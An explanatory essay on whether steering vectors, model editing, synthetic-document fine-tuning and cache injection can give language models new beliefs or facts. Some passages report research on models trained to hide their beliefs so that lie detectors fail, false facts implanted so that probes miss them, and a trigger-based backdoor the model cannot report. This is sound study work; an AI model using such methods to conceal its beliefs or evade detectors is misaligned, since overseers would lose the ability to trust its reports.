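An earlier study, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, seems to disagree about the probes themselves. It concludes that prompting a model to play a historical person changes what it says with little change in how it represents truth. The disagreement is partly about degree, because even in that study the probes rated falsehoods the person would have believed as more true than similar falsehoods the person would have rejected. With prompting, this held for all 15 historical personas. But the believed falsehoods still scored well below ordinary truths. On a scale where typical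 false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, they reached only 0.43 in Llama 3.3 70B, even after the researchers fine-tuned it to play the characters. Statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86.

Probes are also less dependable on models that hide what they believe. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to hide their beliefs and used the models' written reasoning to check what those beliefs were. Detectors that read activations performed much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. The researchers conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes. A shift in a truth probe's output is therefore weak evidence on its own that steering has changed a belief.

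### Giving one person a new attribute

A truth vector needs someone else to supply the statement. REMEDI, which *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (2023) introduced, supplies part of the statement itself. To make a model write about Anita as a lawyer, it works as follows:

1. Record the model's activation at the name "Anita" in the prompt, at one layer. Call this h_entity.
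2. Record a second activation, h_attr, that represents the attribute "is a lawyer".
3. Combine them into a new activation for Anita, z = h_entity + W h_attr + b.
4. Put z in place of the original activation at her name, and let the model continue.

REMEDI takes the model's representation of an attribute in one text, h_attr, and converts it into a steering vector, W h_attr + b, that means roughly "is a lawyer", for example. Adding this vector at one token in another text makes the model write about a person as a lawyer. Training sets the matrix W and the vector b in advance.

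The position where steering is applied determines who the statement is about. If the prompt also mentions Ben, steering doesn't change the activation at his name, so later layers can connect the new profession to Anita alone.

REMEDI is also hard to classify as either recombination or injection. The model already knows what a lawyer is, and the prompt supplies Anita, but neither may contain the fact that she is one. In that case, the link comes from the engineer who chose the attribute. Picking one profession from a thousand equally likely ones takes only about 10 bits of information, but the link is still propositional content that reaches the model through a vector.

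The same paper trains a classifier to estimate whether a model's representation of a person already includes an attribute. Running this classifier before an edit would help show whether the vector added the link or only strengthened an existing one.

### ROME: find a vector, then store it

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, ends with a permanent change to the weights but begins with a steering vector. Chalmers's example of a model that placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome comes from this method. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) sets out the procedure, which it also applies to Mamba, a kind of language model that differs from a transformer. For the Eiffel Tower, the steps would be:

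1. Run a prompt about the tower's location. At the last token of "Eiffel Tower", record the input to the second weight matrix of a feed-forward block. This input is the key, k.
2. Leave the weights alone and use gradient descent to find a value, v, that makes the model answer "Rome" when v replaces the matrix's output at that token.
3. Make a rank-one change to the matrix so that the key k now produces v without further help.

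The second step is position-specific steering. If the block's matrix is M, the block normally adds Mk to the residual stream at that token, so replacing Mk with v has the same effect as adding the vector v − Mk. Suppose the first coordinate favours Paris and the second favours Rome. If Mk is (1, 0) and v is (0, 1), the steering vector is (−1, 1), which weakens Paris and strengthens Rome at the tower's name.

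The third step is model editing, not steering. It makes the change permanent and removes the need to locate the name in each new prompt, because the block responds to the key. But the vector from the second step already introduces the proposition, since it makes the model give the new answer.

| Intervention | Where it acts | What the vector supplies | What the prompt and model supply |
|---|---|---|---|
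| Eiffel Tower vector | The comma after the name | A preference for Rome over France | The tower, and perhaps its link with Rome |
| Truth direction | The end of a statement | A verdict | The whole statement |
| REMEDI | A person's name | An attribute | The person and the concept |
| ROME, before it changes the weights | The last token of a name | A new answer about the subject | The subject and the question |

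*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) suggests that the success of a factual edit depends heavily on where it is made. The paper's editing method, ROME, worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the model was most likely to give the new answer to reworded questions and keep its answers about similar subjects unchanged. Editing the attention heads in late layers instead led the model to repeat the new fact by rote.

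A high success rate on the edited sentence alone is weak evidence that an edit worked. The researchers tested 7,500 false facts on GPT-2-XL and 2,000 on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning made GPT-J give the new answer 100% of the time, but the model then answered nearly 90% of the questions about neighbouring subjects incorrectly. A constant vector that credits Alan Turing with discovering radium fails in the same way. The other methods in the comparison either spread the new answer to unrelated subjects or failed to give it when the wording changed, while ROME did well on both counts.

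Even so, in Chalmers's example the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. ROME attaches its change to the tower's name, which this prompt does not contain. A vector added only at "Eiffel Tower" would fail on this prompt for the same reason.

### A Moon made of cheese

Matrix steering tries to change a fact without singling out a name. It replaces the activation h with Wh + b, so the change depends on the input at every token. To find W and b, its developer ran pairs of texts through a model, one giving the true claim that the Moon consists of rock and the other a false claim about cheese. Ridge regression then found the transformation that best turned the first set of activations, aᵢ, into the second, tᵢ, by minimising

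Σ |Waᵢ + b − tᵢ|² + λ|W|²

The last term penalises large values in W, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The developer repeated this for each layer in turn, accounting for the changes made in earlier layers.

The penalty made a large difference to Gemma 3 1B, a model with about a billion parameters. When λ was low, its descriptions of the Moon switched between rock and cheese within a sentence. When λ was above 1,500, its answer to whether the Moon is made of cheese was "a resounding *yes*", followed by an invented scientific explanation.

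The developer says a high penalty removes noise and keeps the main difference in meaning. Ridge regression does work roughly like that. It multiplies the fitted effect of each direction by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the total squared variation of the original activations along that direction. With the penalty λ at 1,500, a direction where s² is 150,000 keeps 99% of its influence, while one where s² is 150 keeps 9%. But a high penalty also makes the intervention less sensitive to differences between inputs. The most fluent answer about cheese therefore came from a setting that depended less on the input, which weakens the example as evidence for input-dependent steering.

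The evidence is thin, consisting of a few sample outputs with no success rate and no comparison with a constant vector. Asking the same steered model about Mars would show whether it had learned a false fact about the Moon or a general tendency to associate space with cheese. The invented explanation shows that a model can build on a claim instead of only repeating it, but that too may be a weak sign of belief, since a model can do the same when asked to write fiction.

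### How deep do the changes go?

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed tests that come close to Schwitzgebel's idea of belief as a wide pattern of tendencies. The tests check whether a model uses an implanted fact in other tasks, whether it holds on to the fact under pressure, and whether its activations represent the fact in the same way as facts learned in ordinary training.

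One of their false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believed this should use 450°F when it writes code for a smart oven. It should also allow for the higher temperature when it recommends safety rules for a commercial bakery or estimates the bakery's maintenance budget, although neither question mentions the fact. The researchers pressured the model by telling it that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

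The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods. The first was a system prompt, the most effective of 20 that another model wrote to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, a newer weight-editing method than ROME. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which further trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

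| Method | Uses the fact in related tasks | Keeps it under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing prompt | Usually | Often not |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | No |
| Synthetic documents | Usually | Usually, unless the fact is absurd |

AlphaEdit often implanted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the others. This is the most relevant result for targeted steering, since AlphaEdit also works by changing what a model retrieves about a subject. If a vector at the word "cake" only changed the answer to a question about baking temperature, it would probably fail in the same way on a question about maintenance budgets. The comparison is inexact because Slocum and colleagues had to break the detailed stories they wanted to implant into single-sentence edits to suit AlphaEdit. They also did not test steering vectors, and a vector trained on a fact's consequences as well as the fact itself might do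 better.

Both prompting and synthetic documents usually reversed the readings of standard truth probes, so that the false claim looked true and the true one false. Yet prompted models often abandoned the false claim when challenged. Reversing a truth probe therefore wouldn't show that a steering vector had changed a model's beliefs more deeply than a prompt can.

The researchers also trained stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted with synthetic documents, including all those about events after the model's training. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probes detected, since the probes may have picked up other peculiarities of the synthetic text.

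Training on synthetic documents has limits too. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. For less absurd claims, more reasoning made little difference. A model trained on the cake story acknowledged that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F.

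How convincingly a model speaks doesn't reliably predict how firmly it will hold a claim. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each historical character. The model gave the character's identity in 98.4% of tests. But when they had it state one of the character's false beliefs and then asked whether it was sure, it defended the belief only 14.2% of the time. That rose to 62.3% with a longer method, which trained the model on the character's worldview and on its descriptions of itself. A steered model that calls itself Marie Curie could likewise abandon her beliefs when first challenged.

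Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, show that training can change how a model treats a new fact in its prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, placing each fact in a labelled part of the prompt before its document. They then tested the model by putting in facts it had never seen. An answer counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on facts from two public datasets.

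The trained model also showed fewer internal signs of disbelief. The researchers converted its middle-layer activations into the words they made most likely and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". The original model produced many of these when it processed a false fact from the prompt, but the trained model processed such facts much like true ones. It was still easier to persuade that a fact was false than a model trained on documents about that fact. It also did less well with events that happened after its training, because it tended to say the information came from the prompt.

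A steering vector gives the model no text to cite as the source of a fact, so a steered model could pass the rule about naming the prompt without believing the fact more deeply. Putting the model under pressure and asking it indirect questions would be better tests. Researchers could take the vector that ROME computes in its second step, add it at every mention of the subject without changing the weights, and run the cake questions and the four-turn debate. If the model gave the new temperature but planned the bakery around the old one, the vector would have changed an answer but not much of what the model believes.

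## Can a single vector carry information the model did not have?

A single vector can carry information that is in neither a model's weights nor its prompt. With one trained vector, Llama 3.1 8B can predict nearly every word of a thousand-word passage of fan fiction published after the model's release. But a model that can recite a text from a vector often can't use the information in that text. Where a model could reason with information from a vector, the vector seems to have linked a new name to something the model had already learned.

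### The identity of "City 12345"

A fine-tuned model sometimes draws conclusions from facts scattered across its training examples, without having any of those examples in its prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) showed that a steering vector can produce the same effect in Gemma 3 12B.

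In one of their tasks, a codename such as "City 12345" stands for a real city. The training examples give the distance and compass direction between that city and others, but never its name, so it can be identified only by combining a few examples. Suppose the city is Tokyo. Its distance from Paris, about 9,700 km, leaves a circle of possible places. Its distance from Sydney, about 7,800 km, narrows these to two points, and a compass direction can settle which one is right.

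The researchers trained a vector on these examples as follows:

1. Freeze the model's weights and start with a random vector.
2. Give the model a question about the distance or direction between City 12345 and another city. Add the vector at one layer, only at the tokens of the codename.
3. Use gradient descent to adjust the vector so that the correct answer becomes more likely.
4. After training on many such questions, ask the model which city City 12345 is, and ask it other factual questions about the city.

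The steered model could often name the city and answer the other questions, although training had covered only distances and directions. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer: for Tokyo, the vectors were useful only in layers 14 to 16.

In another task, a random six-letter name stands for an undisclosed mathematical function. If the function is 3x + 2, the training examples might show that it turns 4 into 14 and 10 into 32. The researchers then tested whether the model could describe the function in words and in code. Vectors worked best in the early layers for this function.

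Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains a small change to the weights. LoRA at every layer learned the training tasks but almost entirely failed to identify the cities and functions. LoRA at a single layer did much better, and the vectors did at least as well. The researchers suspect that LoRA at every layer overfitted, learning to answer the training questions without identifying what connected them. A vector at one layer has fewer ways to fit hundreds of distances separately, so making the codename mean Tokyo may be the easiest way to get them all right.

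The single-layer LoRA acted much like a steering vector, although people usually think of fine-tuning as the way to teach a model facts. The researchers recorded what the LoRA added to the activations at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. The 40 additions lay almost exactly along one line. For the function 3x + 2, an averaged vector taken from the LoRA could replace it in the early layers, though the results were less reliable.

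### A new link to an old concept

Wang and colleagues explain these results with what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis." Gemma already represents Tokyo, and many parts of the network use that representation to answer questions about the city. Training finds a vector that makes the codename activate the same representation. The model can then answer questions about Tokyo's country or climate because it learned those facts before this training.

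On this account, the vector links City 12345 to content already in the model. The link is new information, since the identity of City 12345 is in neither the weights nor the prompt. It is also small, like the link REMEDI adds between Anita and the profession of lawyer. But REMEDI starts from a text that states the attribute, whereas none of the training examples for City 12345 name the city.

The function 3x + 2 fits the hypothesis less well. Gemma may well have a representation of Tokyo already, but it probably doesn't have one for every simple formula. The vector may instead have combined "multiply by three" with "add two", which would be recombination.

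The trained vectors give little evidence that training finds one particular representation. If "City 12345" stands for London, the obvious vector to add is the average activation at "London" minus the activation at the codename. Vectors computed this way also worked well in early layers, but they pointed in very different directions from the trained ones. Retraining from a different random start also produced quite different vectors for the same function.

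These results are compatible with the hypothesis if later layers use only a small part of what the vector contains. Suppose those layers identify the city from only the first of three coordinates. The vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) would then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.1. Nobody has shown that this happens in Gemma.

The answer is also hard to read from the vector itself. In a related task, the researchers trained the model to always choose the safe option, then converted a vector taken from LoRA directly into the words it most favoured. These included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce". For the Tokyo vector, the same method produced "teger", "URI" and "engender", and nothing about Japan.

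A stricter test would use a place that the model can't already represent as a city. Researchers could calculate distances and directions to an empty point in the South Pacific and train a vector on those. If the model then answered new distance questions correctly, the vector would have supplied a location without relying on a city the model already knew. Researchers could also invent facts about the place, such as its main export, and check whether the model could draw conclusions from them.

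### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In the city task, the researchers tied the new fact to one subject by adding the vector only at the codename. Another of their experiments shows that a vector can have a conditional effect even without this restriction.

One study trained Gemma to choose risky options when the prompt contained a certain trigger and safe options otherwise, a kind of hidden rule called a backdoor. It added the same vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. The steered model still followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind.

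Attention may explain how the same vector can have a large effect when a trigger is present and little effect otherwise. Steering can change the query that an attention head compares with each earlier token's key. Suppose the trigger's key is (0, 1) and every other token's key is (1, 0). If steering adds (0, 5) to the query, the trigger's score rises by 5 and the other scores stay the same. The head then takes much more information from the trigger, which may push the model towards the risky option. If the trigger is absent, the addition does almost nothing.

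Wang and colleagues have some preliminary evidence for this explanation. When they replaced the last token's queries in every layer with those of the unsteered model, the backdoor stopped working.

However, the model did not learn to report the rule. When the researchers tested whether it could tell that it had a backdoor, the steered model did worse than the original. Steering had made its behavior depend on the trigger without teaching it that it behaved this way. LoRA failed the same test, so this weakness is not specific to vectors.

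Vectors trained on risk without a trigger did better. After learning to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options, the model could describe itself as risky or safe. Kocielnik and colleagues found almost no effect on self-reports with mean-difference vectors made from a model's own choices. Training the vectors may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and tasks.

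### The first steering vectors reproduced sentences

In the city task, the content probably came from the model, but other experiments have tried to put the content into the vector itself. The earliest of these predate the use of steering to change traits. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) reviews this work, which began in 2019 with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. Subramani and two colleagues later coined the term "steering vector" for a vector that makes a frozen model generate one particular sequence exactly, a definition that excludes vectors that make a model more flattering.

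In the 2019 study, the researchers used optimisation to find a vector for each of 150 sentences and added it at every step of the network's processing. With their largest model, they recovered at least 99% of the tokens. Because the vector might simply be storing the words, they also tested random sequences of tokens. Ordinary sentences were easier to recover, as in the later work with GPT-2. But the vectors also reproduced random sequences of up to 28 tokens almost perfectly, which the model could not have done from its knowledge of English.

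In the later experiments with GPT-2, the result depended heavily on the layer. On a scale where 100 means identical text, adding a vector at the first token in a middle layer scored above 99, while adding one just before the model selects each word scored only 6.7. The model's own computation has to turn the fixed vector into a sequence of words, and a vector added that late has no further layers to process it. It makes much the same words more likely at every step and does little to determine their order.

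*ReFT* (2024) reports a larger memory test with the first LLaMA models. Its method changes the activation at the last token of the prompt, at one layer:

h′ = h + (b − r·h)r

Here r is a trained direction of length 1 and b is a trained number. The formula sets the activation's position along r to b. If b is 10, it adds 8r to an activation at position 2 and 5r to one at position 5. For a single prompt, this is the same as adding a fixed vector. In the 7-billion-parameter model, r and b together contain 4,097 numbers.

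After training, this intervention was enough to make the model recite the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* without a mistake. The 13-billion-parameter model recited up to 2,560. But the book was very likely in the models' original training data, so the intervention may have done little more than select which book they recited. Recall was much worse when the researchers scrambled the order of the words, and neither model could recite more than 128 random tokens.

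The random tokens are the better measure of new information. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a token picked at random carries about 15 bits, and 128 of them carry about 1,900. *ReFT* gives the amount as over 128 bits, which is far too low.

A second memory test comes closer to injecting facts. The researchers made up a codebook that paired numbered prompts with random tokens, then trained one intervention to make the model output the right token for each number. The intervention could reliably store up to 256 pairs, with near-perfect recall at one layer of the larger model. Those 256 pairs amount to about 3,800 bits of information that could not have been in the weights or the prompt.

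The model still had to distinguish the numbers itself. After the intervention, every activation has the same position along r, so later layers must distinguish the prompts by their other coordinates or by attending to the number. The test also used only one prompt format and single-token answers. It did not show whether the model could use an entry in a sentence or identify the number paired with a given token.

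### How much can one vector hold?

A model's vectors have room for far more than a door code. An input vector in Llama 3.2 1B has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits at 16 bits each. Naming one of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so the vector could in theory specify about 1,930 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B has vectors twice as long, so its theoretical limit is about 3,860 tokens.

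Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of this room a model can use. For each text, they trained one vector by gradient descent so that the model would reproduce the text when given only that vector as its prompt. They never changed the model's weights.

This is a learned prefix with only one vector, m, and is closely related to position-specific steering. Suppose an engineer puts a meaningless token, whose usual input vector is e, in front of the text. Adding m − e at that token gives the first layer m, exactly as if m had been the input vector.

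The smaller Llama could reproduce up to 512 tokens in this way, and Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce 1,568. The vector doesn't have to specify all of these, because the model can predict much of the text itself. After "once upon a", it hardly needs to be told that the next word is "time". To separate the two contributions, Kuratov and colleagues calculated the information gain:

C = H(without the vector) − H(with the vector)

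H is the total surprise of the text, measured in bits. A token that the model gives a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in 1,024 adds 10. If the model gives "time" a probability of 97%, the word adds about 0.04 bits. The gain C is therefore the surprise that the vector removes.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Type of text | Longest text reproduced (tokens) | Extra tokens predicted correctly because of the vector | Information gain (bits) |
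|---|---|---|---|
| Published books | 1,568 | 1,094 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction from after October 2024 | 1,568 | 1,072 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 623 | 4,541 |

The model could reproduce only about half as many tokens of random words, yet the information gain was nearly the same. So a vector's limit depends on how surprising the text is, not how long it is. Each model had a threshold and could reproduce any text whose total surprise fell below it.

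The fan fiction matters most for whether a vector can add information, because the stories came out after Llama 3.1 8B. They were in neither the model's training data nor the prompt, so nearly 4,800 bits about each story must have come from the vector. That is only about 7% of the vector's theoretical capacity, but counted purely in bits, it is enough for more than 350 four-digit codes, so if steering usually fails to add facts, limited capacity is not the reason.

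### From nearly perfect to exact recall

Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. But they gave the model the correct preceding text before each prediction, so one mistake could not lead to another. In ordinary use, a model has to continue from its own output.

In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (*Progressive Cramming*, 2026) found that vectors that scored 99.1% when the model saw the true text reproduced only 0.4% of it when the model wrote freely. The few errors the model made when it saw the true text were nearly all in the first two tokens, so when it wrote freely, it started wrongly and went on to write something else.

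Their solution was to build up the text gradually:

1. Train the vector until the model gets the first token right.
2. Add the next token of the text and continue training from the current vector until the model gets every token right.
3. Repeat until the model can no longer reach perfect accuracy within a fixed amount of training.

With Llama 3.1 8B, this reached an average of 1,438 tokens without errors, although the number varied widely between texts. Surprising tokens generally took more training steps to add than predictable ones, which is consistent with the results on information gain.

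This recall is fragile because training moved on as soon as the correct token ranked barely above the next most likely one. Generating text token by token produces slightly different rounding than processing the whole text at once, and the difference was sometimes enough to change which token ranked first. With ordinary decoding, the model recovered only about 68% of the text. Requiring a clear lead for every token, and giving extra weight to tokens that fell short, raised this to 100% but reduced the average text length to 700 tokens.

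Tarasov and colleagues also found that very different vectors can encode the same text. They trained vectors from the same starting point with different step sizes, and the vectors ended up about one and a half times as far from each other as from where they started. The trained vectors in Gemma showed a similar pattern. In both cases, the vectors don't seem to be fixed entries in a dictionary that all the model's layers share.

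### Reciting is not knowing

If a crammed vector gave the model the meaning of a text, the model should be able to answer questions about it. Tarasov and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions. They crammed the text of each question into a vector and checked whether the model could still choose the right answer. These are the results for SmolLM2-1.7B, counting only questions that the vector reproduced perfectly:

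| Test | With the ordinary text | With only the vector |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 52.4% | 34.6% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 68.7% | 30.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 36.7% | 22.9% |

The vector contained enough information to reproduce every word of the science questions, but the model answered them little or no better than the 25% expected from guessing.

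The vector also did harm when the prompt included the ordinary text, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's score from 61.9% to 40.8% on HellaSwag and from 63.5% to 43.3% on ARC-Easy. The damage was worse when the model had to write its answers. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the researchers crammed five worked examples and the question into one vector. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and the model produced no answers in a valid form. A random vector did little damage, so unfamiliar input alone does not explain the drop.

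The researchers attribute the perfect recall to "brittle steering" rather than to a meaning that the model can use elsewhere. To find the cause, they stopped other tokens from attending to the crammed vector in some layers. Blocking it in the first few layers restored the model's normal performance on HellaSwag but destroyed the recall. Blocking it in the late layers, where it attracted the most attention, changed very little.

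The training objective helps explain this. Cramming looks for the vector e that minimises

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | e, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the i-th token of the text. The formula rewards the model only for producing the right next token after the ones before it. Suppose the text is "The door code is 4071". A perfect vector has to make "4" follow "is" and "0" follow "4". Nothing in the formula rewards the other tendencies in Schwitzgebel's test of belief, such as drawing simple conclusions from the code. Someone can learn a song in a language they don't speak and have the same trouble answering questions about the lyrics.

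Once the model has recited the text, an engineer can get around this limit by removing the vector and leaving the text in place. The model can then use the text like any other prompt and answer questions about it. A vector can therefore deliver new facts, though it would be odd to say that steering gave the model this knowledge, because the model would be using the facts as text.

Vectors that carry new content may not all be as brittle as the crammed vectors. Kuratov and colleagues trained their vectors only to reproduce a text, whereas Wang and colleagues trained theirs on questions whose answers depended on which city the codename meant, and the model could then answer different questions. Perhaps a vector trained on many questions about an invented town would let a model reason about the town. Tarasov and colleagues say that making one vector both perfectly reproducible and faithful in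 meaning is still an open problem.

So far, the experiments with one vector have achieved either flexible use or new content, but not both. The city vectors let a model flexibly use content it probably already had, while the crammed vectors and the codebook gave it new content that it could recall only in a fixed form.

### Reporting an injected concept

Some models can also report that a vector has changed their activations, and occasionally what the vector represents. This looks like another way for a vector to give a model information. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. In one case, Lindsey added a vector made from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed something related to loudness or shouting.

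The model said this before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept to it. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine models in the study, noticing and naming the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent the other details they give, such as how the thought feels.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) points out that a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so a model may name the injected concept without recognising anything about its own state. Detecting the injection requires more, and the two abilities rely on largely separate mechanisms in Gemma 3 27B. At a moderate injection strength, that model detected 10.8% of injections and never reported one that had not happened. Removing the direction associated with refusals raised the detection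 rate to 63.8%, but the model also reported an injection in 7.3% of the trials without one.

A model can correctly answer "yes" when asked whether a vector was injected without having detected it. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to say yes even to unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. This shift fully explained its apparent success at detecting injections. But the model could also identify which of ten sentences contained the injection with up to 88% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and a general preference for "yes" can't explain that result.

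These reports carry little information. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an earlier part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about it. Adding an explanation of how such detection might work to the prompt raised the model's average probability of saying yes after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports stayed below 1%. Given a list of the nine concepts, the model's late layers contained up to 1.66 of the 3.17 bits needed to identify the injected one perfectly. The model nearly always identified programming but never cats or bread.

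Even a model that always identified the concept would not have received a proposition. Chalmers's point about "kill" and "humans" applies because "Alice owes Bob money" and "Bob owes Alice money" both contain the concepts of Alice, Bob and debt. Researchers could make a vector from each sentence, inject one, and ask the model who owes whom. If it answered correctly more often than chance, it would have recovered the relation as well as the concepts.

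A single vector can give a model new information if the prompt defines what the vector means. For example, a user could tell the model that an injected thought about bread means the door is locked, and one about music means it is open. If the model detects bread, it can conclude that the door is locked, which it could not have learned from its weights or the prompt. The vector would carry one bit of information, by selecting between two propositions already in the prompt.

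## What does it take to put new facts into a model without rewriting its prompt?

An engineer can give a frozen model facts that aren't in its prompt by storing them as separate entries and letting the current question determine which entry affects the answer. Constant steering cannot select entries according to the question. The best-tested alternative is to add entries to the cache of keys and values, a memory that transformers already have. How the engineer makes the entries also matters, because a store trained only to reproduce a text may be of little use for answering questions about it.

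### The cache that attention reads

An attention head matches the current token's query q against the key kⱼ of every token so far. It then averages their values vⱼ, the information they pass on, giving more weight to the best matches:

output = Σ wⱼvⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

A token's keys and values don't change as the text grows, so the model stores them in a cache instead of recomputing them. When a prompt states a fact, the model retrieves it from this cache while processing later tokens.

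Suppose one entry has the key (4, 0) for Marie Curie and the value (2, 0) for radium, and another has the key (0, 4) for Alan Turing and the value (0, 2) for computing. A question about Curie produces the query (1, 0). The scores are 4 and 0, so the first entry gets 98% of the weight and the output is about (1.96, 0.04). A question about Turing produces the query (0, 1) and an output of about (0.04, 1.96), so the same two entries supply the right fact for each question.

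The simplest way to add entries is to run the model on the facts in advance, save the resulting cache and load it when a user asks a question, as *Knowledge Packs* (2026) does. The model then computes what it would have computed if the facts had been in the prompt. The facts still need the usual chat formatting around them. Without it, accuracy on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, fell by 7 percentage points.

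Changing a fact in an existing cache is harder. When *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) replaced only the keys and values of the changed words, the model still decided as if nothing had changed, at least when it did not reason step by step first. The cache entries for later tokens already contained conclusions drawn from the old version. For example, if a cached form gives an applicant's age as 15, later entries may represent the applicant as too young. Adding a short correction at the end of the cache worked better.

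*KBLaM* (Wang, Isazawa and colleagues, 2024) created entries directly from a table of facts. Each fact has a name, a property and a description of that property. For example, the name could be that of a software tool and the property its purpose. A separate network turns the name and property into one vector and the description into another. Trained matrices then convert the first vector into a key and the second into a value for Llama 3 8B. The researchers also trained extra query matrices, but did not change the model's original weights.

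KBLaM trained its matrices on about 120,000 invented facts to teach them to convert facts in general, so adding another fact takes no further training. On invented facts held out from training, the model answered about as well as it did with the facts in its prompt, and it could use a store of more than 10,000 facts. It did worse on facts from real company emails, but still better than with no facts at all. It also learned to decline when the store did not contain the answer. But compressing a description into a vector of fixed length can lose exact names and numbers, so KBLaM would be a poor way to store a door code. *SR-KI* (2025) organises facts in the same way, with the subject and relation as the key.

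### Prometheus Mind

Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, tried to give a frozen Qwen3-4B a memory for facts that users mention, such as their jobs. Several methods close to steering failed before one that used a key and a value succeeded:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average the embeddings (input vectors) of the fact's parts and add them to the activations | The model ignored them |
| Train a network to convert the fact into an activation | No effect on the text |
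| Replace the activations at layer 35 of 36 with the fact's embeddings | Loops such as "Mark Mark Mark" |
| Train the whole injector at once | 100% on training facts, 0% on held-out facts |
| Add a key and value at layer 35, for the first word of the answer only | 7 of 8 held-out facts correct |

In the successful version, the value is

v = α|h| · W_word / |W_word|

where W_word is the row of the model's output matrix for the answer, |h| is the length of the model's activation, and α sets the strength. If the answer is "chef", the value points in the direction that makes "chef" the most likely next word. This works for new facts because the output matrix already has a row for every word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. When Wind trained a network to produce the values instead, it got all 68 training facts right and none of the 8 held-out ones.

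The table may overstate the advantage of keys and values over steering. The key-value method also caused loops until Wind restricted it to the first word, and the paper does not report trying the same restriction with the replaced activations. A steering vector that pointed towards "chef" and was added only once, this close to the end of the model, might have worked just as well. The test also didn't require attention to select among competing facts, because small separate networks, called adapters, had already selected one.

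The complete system answered 94.4% of 54 easy test cases correctly, but only 19.4% of 36 hard ones and 57.6% of all 132. Most errors arose before the injection, at the step where the adapters identified which relation a sentence expressed, which they did correctly only 47.3% of the time. The system also failed on every sentence with several subjects or several objects, and it can inject only one token, so it can't yet answer "New York".

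If a user asks where her husband works, the adapters and ordinary program code look up his name and then his city. The model receives only the result. The system can therefore combine two stored facts, but this doesn't show that the model can combine them on its own.

### A trained cache in place of a document

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained a small cache to stand in for a long document. They froze the model's weights and used gradient descent to adjust only the cache's keys and values at every layer.

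The first attempt trained the cache to predict the document's text. The cache memorised the text almost perfectly while using 107 times less memory than the document's ordinary cache, but it did poorly on other kinds of questions, as crammed vectors do.

They solved this with a procedure called self-study:

1. Put a chunk of the document in the prompt and have the model hold a conversation with itself about it.
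2. Remove the chunk and load the small cache instead.
3. Adjust the cache until the model predicts each word of the conversation as it did with the chunk in view.

The quantity they minimised is

L = Σ KL(p(next token | chunk, conversation so far) ‖ p(next token | cache, conversation so far))

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same. The cache therefore learns to reproduce the chunk's effect on answers to many kinds of questions, instead of the chunk's wording.

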